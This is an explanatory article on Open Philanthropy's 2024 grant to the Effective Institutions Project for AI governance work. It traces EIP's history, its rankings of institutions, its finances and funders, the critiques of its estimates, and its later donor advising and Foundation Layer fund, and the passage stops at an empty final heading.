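# Open Philanthropy's grant to the Effective Institutions Project for AI governance work

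## How the Effective Institutions Project came to work on AI, 2020 to 2022

In September 2024 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended $400,000 over two years for the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), a small nonprofit that studies powerful institutions and advises donors. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Effective Institutions Project AI Governance Work*, lists four uses for the money, all related to AI governance: fundraising, philanthropic advising, research and outreach.

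Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out, often by explicit calculation, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. EIP began in the same movement, and much of its early history took place on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

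Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, laws, policies, processes, politics and institutions that will affect how AI turns out for society. The definition covers companies as well as governments. Within this field, the funder cares most about AI that could change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The document also describes sign uncertainty, a difficulty that recurs throughout EIP's early history. The term means that often nobody knows whether reaching a given policy goal would help or hurt. For example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers the average to 20, so each unit of benefit costs twice as much.

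Philanthropic advising means helping donors choose what to fund, through briefings, research, events and grant recommendations. When EIP began, it had no plans to advise donors on AI.

### A working group on decisions

In December 2020 Ian David Moss, Vicky Clayton and Laura Green announced on the EA Forum that they would act as a focal point for people interested in "improving institutional decision-making". The phrase came from a 2017 article by Jess Whittlestone for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The article ranked the problem among the world's most pressing, arguing that better decisions in important institutions would help with almost every other problem. Moss was an independent consultant to foundations, government agencies and large charities, Clayton managed data science at a British research centre on children's social care, and Green had co-founded the effective altruism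 group in France. All three were volunteers.

The announcement mentions AI safety only as a comparison, as one of the "classic" causes that had been studied far more. The founders wanted to improve the technical quality of the most important decisions and align them more closely with effective altruist values. They planned to rank the world's institutions by how much good could come of engaging with them, review the research on what improves decisions, write a research agenda, build a directory of resources and connect people already in the field. They hoped to make their first recommendations by the end of 2021 about where such efforts would do the most good.

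The group surveyed its supporters in the spring of 2021, and 74 people answered. Most of those who commented on the definition disliked the part about effective altruist values, because outsiders might suspect an attempt to align institutions with an ideology. Respondents also scored possible activities from zero to five, and reviewing the evidence on what works scored highest. Funding recommendations, which later became EIP's main business, scored three, and only 9% of respondents gave them the highest priority.

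By June 2021 the group had become the Effective Institutions Project and received its first funding. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report records a $20,417 payment in April for Moss to work part-time for three to four months on a framework for identifying key institutions. The group had asked for $70,000, but the fund, which supports projects that serve the effective altruism movement, was not comfortable committing that much up front.

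Max Daniel, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, doubted that anyone had a considered answer to whether making a given institution better at its job would be good for the world. Daniel's example of this sign uncertainty was whether it would help or harm to make the US Department of Defense more rational at forecasting progress in AI. Daniel also worried that popular tools such as forecasting mostly help an institution reach the goals it already has, whatever they are. The report contrasted this with AI governance, where Daniel thought progress since 2017 had come largely from people who worked on AI full-time and built up knowledge and contacts specific to it. Daniel wanted other causes to copy that approach and was sceptical of a broad strategy for improving institutions in general, which EIP was then pursuing.

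The fund nonetheless paid for the next step. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) records $25,000 for five months in which Moss and a team of volunteers would complete the list of key institutions. Part of the money went to a review of research and to running discussion groups. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues wrote that the reservations had not changed. The two awards add up to $45,417, consistent with the total of "over $45,000" in the EA Forum's *Effective Institutions Project* entry as of July 2022; the $70,000 was only a request. Open Philanthropy had by then given the fund itself $500,000, but the fund's records do not show any of that money going to EIP.

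Larger support came from outside the movement. The Packard Foundation, a large foundation in California, gave $300,000 in core support to what it described as a newly established working group. In an April 2022 hiring notice, the Effective Institutions Project named its main funders as Packard and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on the long-term future.

### The framework of 2021

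The first grant paid for a framework that EIP published in August 2021. It describes two ways better decisions inside an institution could improve the world. An institution can change its goals to include the interests of everyone its decisions affect, not just its most powerful or visible stakeholders. Or it can get better at reaching its existing goals, for example by considering more options or making more accurate predictions. The second approach is dangerous when the goals are bad. A ministry that serves its own citizens at everyone else's expense will do more damage as it becomes more competent, so EIP tells users to check for bad goals before they start.

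To compare many institutions at once, the framework estimates how much is at stake in each institution's decisions, how far a large and well-designed effort could improve them, and how much of that improvement other reformers would bring about anyway. It can measure the result over the next ten years in wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs), which extend the health economist's measure of a year in good health to cover life satisfaction generally. It can also measure the result over the next hundred years as a reduction in existential risk, meaning the risk of a disaster that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential.

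One of the worked examples is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Moss and the other contributors estimated that existential risk from pandemics this century was at most 3%, and that the FDA's actions could affect at most 5% of that risk, or 0.15 percentage points. Adding food-system collapse and all other risks brings the maximum to 0.171 points. They guessed that deliberate reform could remove 60% of this and that others would achieve half of that reduction anyway, which leaves at most about 0.05 points. They thought the reduction was more likely to be between 0.0001 and 0.001 points, which is 50 to 500 times lower. This gap matters because the next publication used the same kind of model for its headline numbers.

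### Ranking the world's institutions

The Effective Institutions Project published *A Landscape Analysis of Institutional Improvement Opportunities* in March 2022, with Moss as project director and lead author. The team compiled 1,207 candidates by merging existing lists of major employers, foundations, universities and corporations, then adding government agencies and political parties. It also counted which organisations' staff appeared most often on 55 global commissions, and the United Nations and the World Bank were among the most frequent. The team asked 92 experts to nominate the most powerful or influential institutions in the world, and thirty replied. Two of them had roles at Open Philanthropy: Luke Muehlhauser, a programme officer for AI governance and policy, and Carl Shulman, an adviser. Muehlhauser also commented on a draft. About a third of respondents had some connection to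 effective altruism, and Moss said that they and the other respondents mostly picked the same institutions.

The team shortlisted institutions that had two nominations or a presence on four commissions, and added a few on its own judgement, for a total of 77. Volunteers then wrote profiles of three to five pages on 41 of these, covering all of the top priority tier and 77% of the second. On a scale of how far to trust each profile, 24 were rated "basic", meaning written by someone with no special knowledge, and 17 "enhanced", meaning written by a knowledgeable author or reviewed by one outside expert. None reached "robust", which required several outside reviewers.

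The profiles were used in a model with more than 1,700 variables, which assumed a $100 million budget and a tailored strategy for each institution. Seven institutions ranked in the top ten over both ten-year and hundred-year horizons: Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President, the US National Security Council and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. The other three were Google, China's State Council and the World Health Organization on the ten-year list, and Alphabet, the European Union and the US Congress on the hundred-year list.

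AI entered EIP's work through these rankings. DeepMind and OpenAI were the two large laboratories that openly aimed to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across many kinds of intellectual task. The database that the team used gave much higher estimates of existential risk for AI than for other dangers, so any institution close to AI rose in the hundred-year ranking. The two laboratories also ranked high over ten years, because the team expected their products to be widely used by then. It also thought that OpenAI, with about 250 employees and altruistic origins, would be more open to correction than an older company. The same profile reports that several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had left to form Anthropic, which gives some reason to doubt this. Amazon and Meta owed their places in the ten-year ranking as much to their existing products and reach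 as to AI.

The agreement between the two lists surprised EIP. EIP attributed some of it to the method, because the ten-year estimates included extreme scenarios and gave institutions credit for preparing for them. Many of the same institutions remained on the lists under the more cautious lower-bound estimates, but none of the examples given (the US presidency, Google, Meta and the Politburo) is a dedicated AI laboratory.

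### What the numbers amount to

According to the analysis's summary for donors, $100 million a year, well spent, could be worth 4 to 30 million lives over a decade, or could eliminate up to one-tenth of all existential risk over a century. Over ten years, that spending would total $1 billion, or about $33 to $250 per life. The framework's estimate of the cost of averting a child's death through anti-malaria work, a benchmark for effective charity, was about $4,000.

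The range follows from the wellbeing estimates for the top ten institutions. In the median scenario, these could yield up to 7 billion WELLBYs, which EIP equated with roughly 30 million lives. The lower-bound estimate was 900 million WELLBYs, or just under 4 million lives at the same rate. Even the $250 figure is optimistic, because it assumes that donors capture the whole of an opportunity, and EIP warned that any real campaign would capture only some of it.

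The summary and the body of the text give different estimates of how much existential risk the work could remove. The team put the total risk over the next century at about 8%, from what it called an eyeball synthesis of published estimates, and thought that work on the 41 institutions could remove up to 1.2 percentage points. That is 15% of the risk, but the summary gives one-tenth. EIP does not explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the summary counts only the top ten institutions. They accounted for just over 70% of the possible reduction, and 70% of 1.2 points is 0.84 points, or about a tenth of 8%. Ten institutions at $100 million each would also cost $1 billion, the same as ten years at $100 million. On this reading, the 15% reduction from all 41 institutions would cost $4.1 billion.

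A commenter on the EA Forum asked Moss what the $100 million figure meant. If $1 billion in total cut the risk by about one percentage point, the work was extraordinarily cheap. But the total would be $10 billion if EIP meant $100 million a year for a century, and $100 billion if it meant that much every year for each of ten institutions. Moss replied that each estimate was for a single commitment of $100 million to one institution, perhaps spread over several years, with the effects counted over a century. The yearly figure was based on funders supporting work on several institutions. The cheapest reading was therefore correct, provided that the estimates for each institution were of the right order of magnitude. The commenter called this quite optimistic.

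Moss had never asked readers to take the absolute figures literally. The whole exercise, including the survey, the lists and the model, took 250 to 300 hours, so the team spent at most about seven hours per profile on average. The intervals were very wide, and the team had cared more about ranking the institutions correctly than about the amounts. That is a better defence of the estimates of lives saved than of the prominence of AI, because the high estimates of AI risk also affected the ranking. EIP acknowledged that if the database drew too heavily on researchers who were unusually pessimistic about AI, the hundred-year ranking would be inaccurate too.

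### What readers objected to

The first complaint was that EIP had published its conclusions without the model behind them. Moss offered the spreadsheet on request, then posted it publicly.

A commenter who worked in AI governance said the list seemed to reflect how important the institutions were, with little sign that anyone had studied whether they could change. The commenter pointed to Meta, whose profile described leaders who treated internal protest and outside scrutiny as a normal part of doing business. The White House looked easy to change, but a new administration can drop whatever the last one adopted. The commenter also asked whether the emphasis on AI reflected the method or the choice of experts, and found the list neither especially new nor something a person could act on. Others asked how anyone would influence Amazon, and to do what. Moss answered that the model did account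 for difficulty, by assuming that large, bureaucratic or socially distant organisations were harder to influence, and that specific strategies would come later in the year.

Another reader, Sam, disputed the claim that opportunities were concentrated in a few places. Powerful institutions are often harder to influence, and a reform may need a trial in a city or state before a national government will adopt it. The survey had covered only power, and the model included only institutions that had passed that filter. Moss pointed to the top ten's 70% share and doubted that it would fall below 55% if the team modelled all 77, but put overall confidence in the claim at "moderately low" and called it a working hypothesis. Sam's argument was stronger, because a small, obscure regulator that would be cheap to improve had little chance of making the short list, so the model could not show whether such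 bodies were better opportunities.

Someone also asked why Open Philanthropy was missing. Moss replied that it had been on the short list, but only in the third tier, and that nobody had written a profile of it. As far as Moss recalled, it had received a single nomination. Moss doubted that it would have ranked near the top, because funders are usually at least one step removed from the most important decisions.

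### From research to regranting

EIP was about to take up that position itself. Moss explained in the comments that the group did not expect to run its own programmes in the near term, and would instead use its relationships with funders, links to career advisers and network of experts to strengthen other people's projects or help new ones start. In November 2022, when it was hiring again, EIP still called itself a global working group. It called itself a philanthropic advisory and research organisation in its December post launching the EIP Innovation Fund.

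The Innovation Fund was a pilot in regranting, which means collecting donors' money and passing it on to projects that the fund's manager selects. SoGive Grants, a small effective altruist funder, and one private donor paid for the first round. EIP had found nearly 200 opportunities during the year and made preliminary evaluations of 45. A project was eligible if its plan involved at least one important institution acting differently than it otherwise would. EIP looked for projects that would have a very large effect if they succeeded and that explained clearly how the work would change an institution's behaviour. For example, a roundtable designed to get the main companies in an industry to sign an agreement would meet the second criterion, but fellowships for academics to publish papers about the industry's problem would not.

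The staff also planned to consider what their own involvement would add. A project in a field with plenty of willing donors would probably raise its money eventually, so EIP leaned towards newer, smaller and more obscure groups. It planned to split its recommendations about equally among effective altruist organisations, those adjacent to the movement and those outside it. Although the fund was not specifically for AI, EIP said it was most interested in efforts to change particular institutions, especially those its landscape analysis had highlighted, most of which were central to AI. It expected to finish its first recommendations by the end of January 2023 and to refer the best projects to a wider circle of donors, because the projects could use many times what the fund held. Some recommendations would stay confidential because certain grantees preferred to work out of public view.

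## The September 2024 grant and what is public about it

EIP had begun advising donors and passing on their money through the Innovation Fund, and the 2024 grant paid for similar work on AI. Open Philanthropy describes the grant publicly in two sentences. In the first, it gives the amount, the term and the four purposes. In the second, it assigns the grant to Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a programme that builds up the people, organisations and funding for work on very large risks.

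### What the money was for

EIP's tax filing for 2024, reproduced on the charity-data website Siviq, gives two examples of philanthropic advising. EIP earned $20,000 for helping to establish an AI governance grantmaking practice and $10,000 for leading an educational series on AI and philanthropy. Research would include studying the institutions that shape AI and assessing projects a donor might support. Outreach would mean finding and talking to people who do not yet fund such work.

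Fundraising is the hardest of the four purposes to interpret because the wording leaves unclear who would receive the money raised. EIP might have used the grant to raise funds for itself, in which case the results would appear in its own accounts, or for AI governance projects run by other groups, in which case they would appear in theirs. EIP classed only $43,727 of its 2024 spending, or 6%, as fundraising, a heading that American charities use for the cost of seeking contributions to themselves. That fits the second reading slightly better, although the grant began only in the last third of the year.

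Open Philanthropy had a separate programme for potential risks from advanced AI, which would have been the obvious source of funding for AI policy work. That programme gave $400,000 over two years to GovAI, a research organisation that also helps build the AI governance research community. The GovAI grant came after October 2024, so probably within months of EIP's. Open Philanthropy says the programme also gave the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change $636,000 over two years, but its page on that grant has no date.

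The grant came from the capacity-building programme, which implies that EIP's success should be judged by whether more donors, money or capable people enter the field, rather than by papers and briefings, as a policy institute's could be. This is an inference from the programme's name and the grant's four purposes, two of which are about moving money. The choice of programme may also have a more mundane explanation, such as which staff already knew EIP.

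On the grant page, Open Philanthropy does not explain why it chose EIP, what it expected EIP to achieve or whether anyone would evaluate the results. It also does not say how the money was to be split among the four purposes, so the description would fit whether EIP spent nine-tenths of the grant on research or one-tenth. Open Philanthropy's pages on the other two grants are also only a few sentences long, so the brevity is not particular to EIP. The page on the Tony Blair Institute grant gives slightly more detail, naming Jakob Mökander as the project's leader and listing papers, roundtables and policy briefings as the planned output.

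The sum was small for the funder. A list of Open Philanthropy's grants shows it near awards ranging from $69,900 to $8.4 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the organisation's total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion. The grant averages $200,000 a year, or about 0.02% of that total. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the total, and Open Philanthropy had renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect their growing role. It also expanded its partnerships team from two people to ten, so it now does some of the same work with donors that it paid EIP to do.

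### What it meant for EIP's budget

At $200,000 a year, the grant would have covered about 27% of the $727,915 that EIP spent in 2024. Almost three-quarters of that spending went on pay and benefits. EIP reported two employees and 14 people working remotely from outside the United States. Its chief executive, Ian David Moss, received $160,000 including benefits.

EIP was not short of money at the time. It had become a separate corporation only in 2023, when it took in $435,000. In 2024 its revenue rose to $1,693,304, and it finished the year with a surplus of $965,389. Subtracting the full $400,000 grant would still leave a surplus of over $565,000. At the end of December it had net assets of $1.33 million, enough for about 22 months at that year's rate of spending, although donors had restricted $310,000 of this to particular uses.

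The filing also shows that EIP gave away little money through its own accounts. It paid $25,000 to Third Plateau, in Berkeley, for an AI governance research project and $17,000 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities for another AI governance project. The $17,000 settled a commitment from 2023, so only the $25,000 counts among the 2024 expenses.

Contributions to EIP in 2024 totalled $1,662,271, but the public copy of the filing leaves out the donors' names. Impala, another website that profiles charities, puts the largest grant that year at about $610,000. Another donor may have given more than Open Philanthropy, or a single intermediary may have paid out both Open Philanthropy's $400,000 grant and a $210,000 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which add up to $610,000. In the second case, the full $400,000 arrived in 2024 and made up 24% of the year's contributions. A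 $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation would then bring the identifiable money to $760,000, leaving roughly $900,000 from donors who have not been publicly named.

Charity Navigator's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* gives no score for EIP because Charity Navigator has not received the data it needs to calculate one.

### The other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises applications and evaluations on behalf of donors. In 2024 and 2025 the donor in its main round was the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Evaluators work in groups called tracks. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that the six evaluators on the Main Track recommended nothing for EIP, while the three on the Freedom Track recommended $145,000. EIP had already been promised a "speculation grant" of $210,000, an award that some applicants get before the evaluation is complete.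 Under the fund's rules, the larger amount applies.

Most of the 2025 award depended on EIP raising money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $378,000, of which $356,000 again came from the Freedom Track. Only $20,000 was unconditional, and EIP had already been awarded that as a speculation grant. The remaining $358,000 was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add 25 cents for every dollar EIP raised elsewhere by March 31, 2026. EIP therefore needed $1,432,000 in outside donations to collect the full amount. The announcement came before the deadline, so it does not show how much EIP collected.

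Applicants choose their own matching rate, from 25 cents to four dollars. EIP chose the lowest, which may have earned it a larger pledge. The fund's algorithm favoured applicants who accepted matching and took into account the good that the required outside money would do, and a low rate requires more outside money.

The Packard Foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* lists two one-year grants of $150,000, both from the foundation's work on democracy, rights and governance. The 2024 grant supported EIP's Revitalizing American Governance project, and the 2025 grant was for general support. Both are separate from the $300,000 Packard had given the original working group. Packard does not mention AI in the purpose of either grant, which suggests that EIP still worked on more than AI when Open Philanthropy paid for its AI work.

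Adding up EIP's income for 2025 is harder. Impala lists payments that year from the American Online Giving Foundation, the Laidir Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation holds an account for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its payment may be Tallinn's money listed under another name. The fund had also become EIP's partner by then, as it explained when it began sharing grant applications with EIP (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025).

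### The complaint about informal grantmaking

Open Philanthropy's silence about its reasons relates to a wider complaint about AI safety funders. One critic had scored grant applications for homelessness services before leading an AI policy advocacy group that depended on donors in the field. The critic checked the careers of grantmaking staff at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. According to the critic, these funders judged most AI governance applications by impression, without a written scoring system. For homelessness services, the reviewers had fixed the points in advance. A rehousing project, for example, could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The critic thought funders could depart from such scores as long as they explained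 why in writing.

The critic also argued that grantmakers in this field cannot easily learn from results. A funder of malaria programmes can track infection rates, but a funder of AI governance may never find out whether a given paper made a catastrophe less likely. Learning from the EIP grant is especially hard because the money does good only if EIP influences a donor, the donor funds a project, the project changes what an institution does, and that change makes AI safer. Each step takes time, and other people are working on all of them.

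Before publishing, the critic sent a draft to the five funders. Several people replied with factual corrections, but the critic thought none of them changed the main point. The charge seems too broad. A call for AI governance proposals from Open Philanthropy includes a section on the criteria for assessing applications, although those criteria may never have applied to a grant from the capacity-building programme. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimate numerically how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and software helps turn these estimates into recommended amounts. The estimates are still personal judgements, and the fund deliberately favours projects that excite at least one evaluator. But it publishes the totals by track, so outsiders can tell that EIP's support there came almost entirely from one small group.

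Coefficient Giving's letter can be read as a defence of flexibility, though it was not a reply to the critic. The organisation's chief executive wanted it to grow without becoming "too bureaucratic" to change course. The letter describes a first grant of $250,000, in 2019, to a student side project that later became MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. A scoring system based on past performance would probably have ranked that project low. The example is weaker than it looks, because it is a selected success and the letter doesn't say how many similar bets failed. A written scoring system could also award points for potential.

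The two sentences on the EIP grant page could rest on a long internal assessment or on one conversation and a good impression, so they cannot settle this dispute. They do support the narrower complaint that other applicants and the public cannot see why EIP got the money. Packard, the traditional foundation, was no more open in this case, since it explains each of its grants to EIP in a single phrase.

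### After the two years

Counting from September 2024, the grant ran out around September 2026. Whether Coefficient Giving renewed it is not established.

EIP received a much larger award in 2026, and one of its funders is connected to the 2024 grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for its 2026 round names Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, as joint sources of the award. The amounts are $133,000, a matching pledge of $336,000, and $1,723,000. The order of the names suggests that the last sum is from Moskovitz. That sum is more than four times the whole 2024 grant and the second-largest amount listed for Moskovitz in that round, after one to Lightcone Infrastructure.

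The fund's list does not connect the 2026 award with Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so it should not count as a renewal of the 2024 grant. Its stated purpose is also wider than the 2024 grant's AI governance work, since it is general support that EIP can spend on any part of its programme.

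## Advising donors and publishing on AI, 2023 to 2026

EIP was already working with AI donors when the 2024 grant began. It described that work in a message on the website of Founders Pledge, a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to donate part of what they earn from their companies. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* is undated, but it is almost certainly from 2024, because EIP wrote the message while raising money for "2025 and beyond". Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, also from 2024, names EIP as one of four AI organisations worth funding.

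By then EIP had held a strategy workshop for AI funders with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research group. EIP said the participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. The workshop therefore probably took place before September, too early for the grant to have paid for it. Because the participants already planned to give the money, the workshop could at most change where it went. EIP did not name any participants or give an example of a plan that changed.

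The second project was a six-session course for donors interested in AI, which EIP was preparing with Forward Global, an organisation for philanthropists. EIP expected the course to run over the coming year, so at least part of it probably fell within the grant's term. It may be the educational series for which EIP's 2024 tax filing records a $10,000 fee, in which case someone other than Open Philanthropy paid for some of it.

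EIP had also commissioned research on how the 2024 elections might affect American AI policy for the rest of the decade. The start and end dates of that work are unknown, so it could have taken place before or after the grant.

In the same message, EIP said AI governance had been a core focus since its founding in 2021. That claim fits poorly with its early history, since AI became prominent in its work only with the 2022 institution ranking. EIP also said that AI now took up most of its resources. If so, donors who gave general support were also mostly funding AI work, and Open Philanthropy was one of several funders behind any given result.

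### The Washington primer

The clearest example of work done during the grant is a guide to the incoming Trump administration. The EA Forum account of EIP's director, IanDavidMoss, lists two EIP hiring notices in spring 2023 and then nothing until this guide, on December 20, 2024. The guide also appeared in EIP's newsletter, which, according to EIP's *Introducing The Observatory*, exists to share what EIP learns from monitoring important institutions.

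Effective Institutions Project's *Navigating the New Reality in DC* started from a summer 2024 survey of experts, nearly half of whom put the US president, Congress or both among the world's five most important institutions. EIP then argued that the new administration would be "high-variance" because its members disagreed with one another, decisions could change overnight, and distrust of established institutions could lead to useful reforms as well as damage. An outsider with good advice might therefore achieve more than usual, though EIP warned that the gains might not last.

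EIP described a best and a worst case for each of five themes and forecast the outcome on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 1 meant the worst case and 9 meant the best, with 0 and 10 reserved for surprises. AI and national security each scored 6, global health and the government's capacity to function each scored 5, and democracy scored 4 "and dropping".

In the best case for AI, the administration would keep or replace the parts of President Biden's executive order that dealt with accidents and misuse, Congress would fund the US AI Safety Institute, and the government would audit leading models before release. In the worst case, the government would spend heavily on military AI and start an arms race with China, while leaving commercial developers unregulated. EIP gave a score slightly above the middle because some of the people proposed for AI posts seemed concerned about the risks and Congress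 mostly showed "benign neglect".

EIP presented its advice as a list of opportunities, with a confidence level for each. It was most confident about influencing AI policy, at "moderate-to-high". It thought the administration's approach was still open to outside input, and that the most likely mistake was cutting corners on safety to compete with China. It had moderate confidence in work on US-China relations, where it recommended unofficial and semi-official talks between the two countries and safeguards such as nuclear hotlines. It was less confident about guiding the Department of Government Efficiency or protecting democratic norms, and least confident about preventing American withdrawal from the World Health Organization.

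EIP warned that withdrawal might come on Trump's first day, and it did. That day Trump also revoked Biden's AI order, whose safety provisions EIP had hoped the administration would keep or replace. Neither event shows whether EIP's score of 6 for AI was a good forecast. Each best case combines several developments that need not occur together, and EIP scored them relative to expectations without saying how it would add them up. EIP reserved its advice on which groups a donor should fund to influence AI policy for closed-door briefings and tailored grant recommendations, so the public text served partly to attract clients.

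### How the advice is supposed to help

Founders Pledge says EIP aims to get governments, technology companies and international bodies to act more safely on AI. EIP does this partly through reports, such as those written by well-placed insiders or those on how to prepare the US National Security Council for AI risks. It also introduces people who would otherwise have little contact, such as safety researchers and staff at the major laboratories.

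People worried about present harms from AI and people worried about a future catastrophe often support similar rules, but they belong to different circles and have different funders. EIP tries to unite them behind reforms that both can accept. It also teaches funders about the field, hoping that more will give and that they will choose grants better, and it recommends specific grants.

As far as Founders Pledge knew, the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) was the only organisation trying to engage large mainstream donors and improve communication between the camps. On its donation page, EIP calls itself the only organisation in the world with a "holistic focus on institutions".

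Other advisers do much of the same work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, employs an AI donor adviser who investigates possible grants. Its services for major donors have included learning series and residential summits, much like EIP's course and workshop. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions both Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as independent advisers in the field. Coefficient Giving's own partnerships team advised more than 20 individual donors to AI safety.

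These advisers work mainly on catastrophic risk, so a narrower version of the claim could still be true. Founders Pledge may have meant that nobody else brought such donors together with funders of, say, civil rights work on AI. The European AI & Society Fund comes close to doing this. In its *Annual report 2025*, the fund says it has 17 funding partners, helps funders keep up with AI and makes connections "across different perspectives". More than half of the organisations it supported worked on social or environmental justice. Mainstream donors have also organised among themselves. Ten foundations formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025).

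Humanity AI was formed after the endorsement, but the European fund had existed since 2020, so even the narrower claim is doubtful. The broader claim about engaging wealthy donors on AI was wrong, and it gives little reason to think that donors who met EIP would otherwise have had no advice.

### The Foundation Layer

In 2026 Tyler John, EIP's Senior AI Program Officer, published *The Foundation Layer*, a guide for donors who want to prepare for artificial general intelligence. John also manages EIP's regranting fund of the same name. Some secondary accounts wrongly call John EIP's founder. The grant ended around September 2026, and the guide may have come out before or after that. The fund's starting date is unknown.

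The Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists five grant areas, all taken from the guide. The first is alignment science, which here means research to make AI systems reliably follow instructions.

The second is technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to check whether countries comply with international treaties. Without such checks, a government has little reason to accept limits that its rivals could secretly break. Coefficient Giving has funded related research on building controls into AI chips.

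The third is defence against pandemics that someone might create with AI's help. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests. AI models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey.

The fourth area is preventing a concentration of power. It covers audits of AI models, tools that help large groups coordinate, human oversight of advanced systems, and the design of economic rules. It complements the first area because an AI system that reliably follows instructions will also follow a would-be dictator's, unless something else prevents it.

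The last area is talent and infrastructure for the other four. Coefficient Giving, for example, has supported BlueDot Impact, whose online AI safety courses have trained more than 4,500 people.

This differs markedly from the 2022 Innovation Fund, which required every project to show how an important institution would act differently. Treaty verification and model audits could still meet that test, but much alignment research could not. EIP's AI fund therefore overlaps more with specialist AI safety funders than its origins suggest.

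Coefficient Giving usually advises donors on their own giving rather than pooling their money, because policy groups benefit from funders who visibly suit their political setting. A conservative group, for example, benefits from having conservative donors, but loses some of that advantage if their money comes through a fund run by someone else.

The fund's page doesn't show how much it has raised or granted. The fund asks people planning major gifts to contact John directly, so even a public total might leave out the largest donations.

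### Giving now or waiting

The guide includes a section on the case for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving had already argued publicly in October 2025 for giving quickly. AI capabilities were advancing fast, which in its view left only a narrow window for donations to have an unusually large effect. It estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

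Coefficient Giving also had reasons to want new donors in particular. Good Ventures did not want to fund every promising project, and many groups did not want to depend on it for most of their income. New funders could also correct mistakes. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to expand its support for technical safety research, and was glad that another fund had acted sooner. These are serious reasons, although Coefficient Giving was also offering to advise anyone who gave at least $250,000 a year.

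The wealth created by AI companies complicates the argument. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one speaker put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. Spending 5% of that a year would come to $20 billion, at least 26 times Coefficient Giving's implied figure for AI safety in 2024. Much of the money will go to other causes, but even a small share could be much larger than today's donations.

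The essay *We need unhobbled donors* draws the opposite conclusion from the same prospect. It argues that a dollar is worth more now because the field will be richer later. Its author, who works on AI safety communications and policy, expects the money to arrive slowly and unevenly. Before then, small donors can start projects that the largest funders would neglect. The author is highly confident that donors should give early, but less sure how large the benefit would be.

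The expected money might also not arrive. The Next Web pointed out that a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the budget for checking AI just as the case for checking it grew stronger. That is a good reason to recruit donors whose wealth does not depend on AI. It is also the best argument for waiting, because a donor who keeps some money in reserve could keep good organisations running after a crash.

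Another objection is that the field may be short of capable people or good plans rather than money, in which case recruiting another donor would achieve little. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* considers how funders could increase their spending 10 or 100 times, and what would hold the field back once money was plentiful. In an essay on the same problem, The Counterfactual argues that expanding existing fellowships and research groups will not be enough.

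These objections weaken the case for simply raising more money, but there is still a good case for early grants that help the field use later money well. Training programmes and new organisations take years to mature, so a funder with billions in 2028 cannot fund experienced staff if nobody trained them in 2026. The Foundation Layer Fund's fifth area fits this reasoning best. Early gifts for policy advocacy are harder to judge, because a campaign for the wrong rule can do harm and a donor who waits may learn which rules work.

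### Whose $70 million?

Accounts of John's career give a total of more than 100 grants worth over $70 million. Most of that money appears to date from an earlier job, so the total probably doesn't show how much EIP has moved to AI governance.

Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Tyler John* describes John as leading Longview's grantmaking on the governance of emerging technologies, especially AI. In *Philanthropic advising*, a funding application on the grantmaking site Manifund, John reported that he had been responsible for $60 million in grants during four years at Longview. The grants funded work on existential risk, which covers more than AI. By then John was independent, and he sought funding to advise several philanthropists for up to six months, mainly on American AI policy and areas that Open Philanthropy neglected. He also hoped to bring about the largest biosecurity prize yet. Neel Nanda,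 an AI safety researcher who was choosing projects for Manifund to support, gave $20,000 and later raised this to $50,000.

If both totals count the same kind of grant, about $60 million of the $70 million came from the Longview years. The remaining $10 million or so covers everything since, including the independent period, so EIP's share could be less than that. John did not say how many grants made up the $60 million.

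### What an adviser has to move

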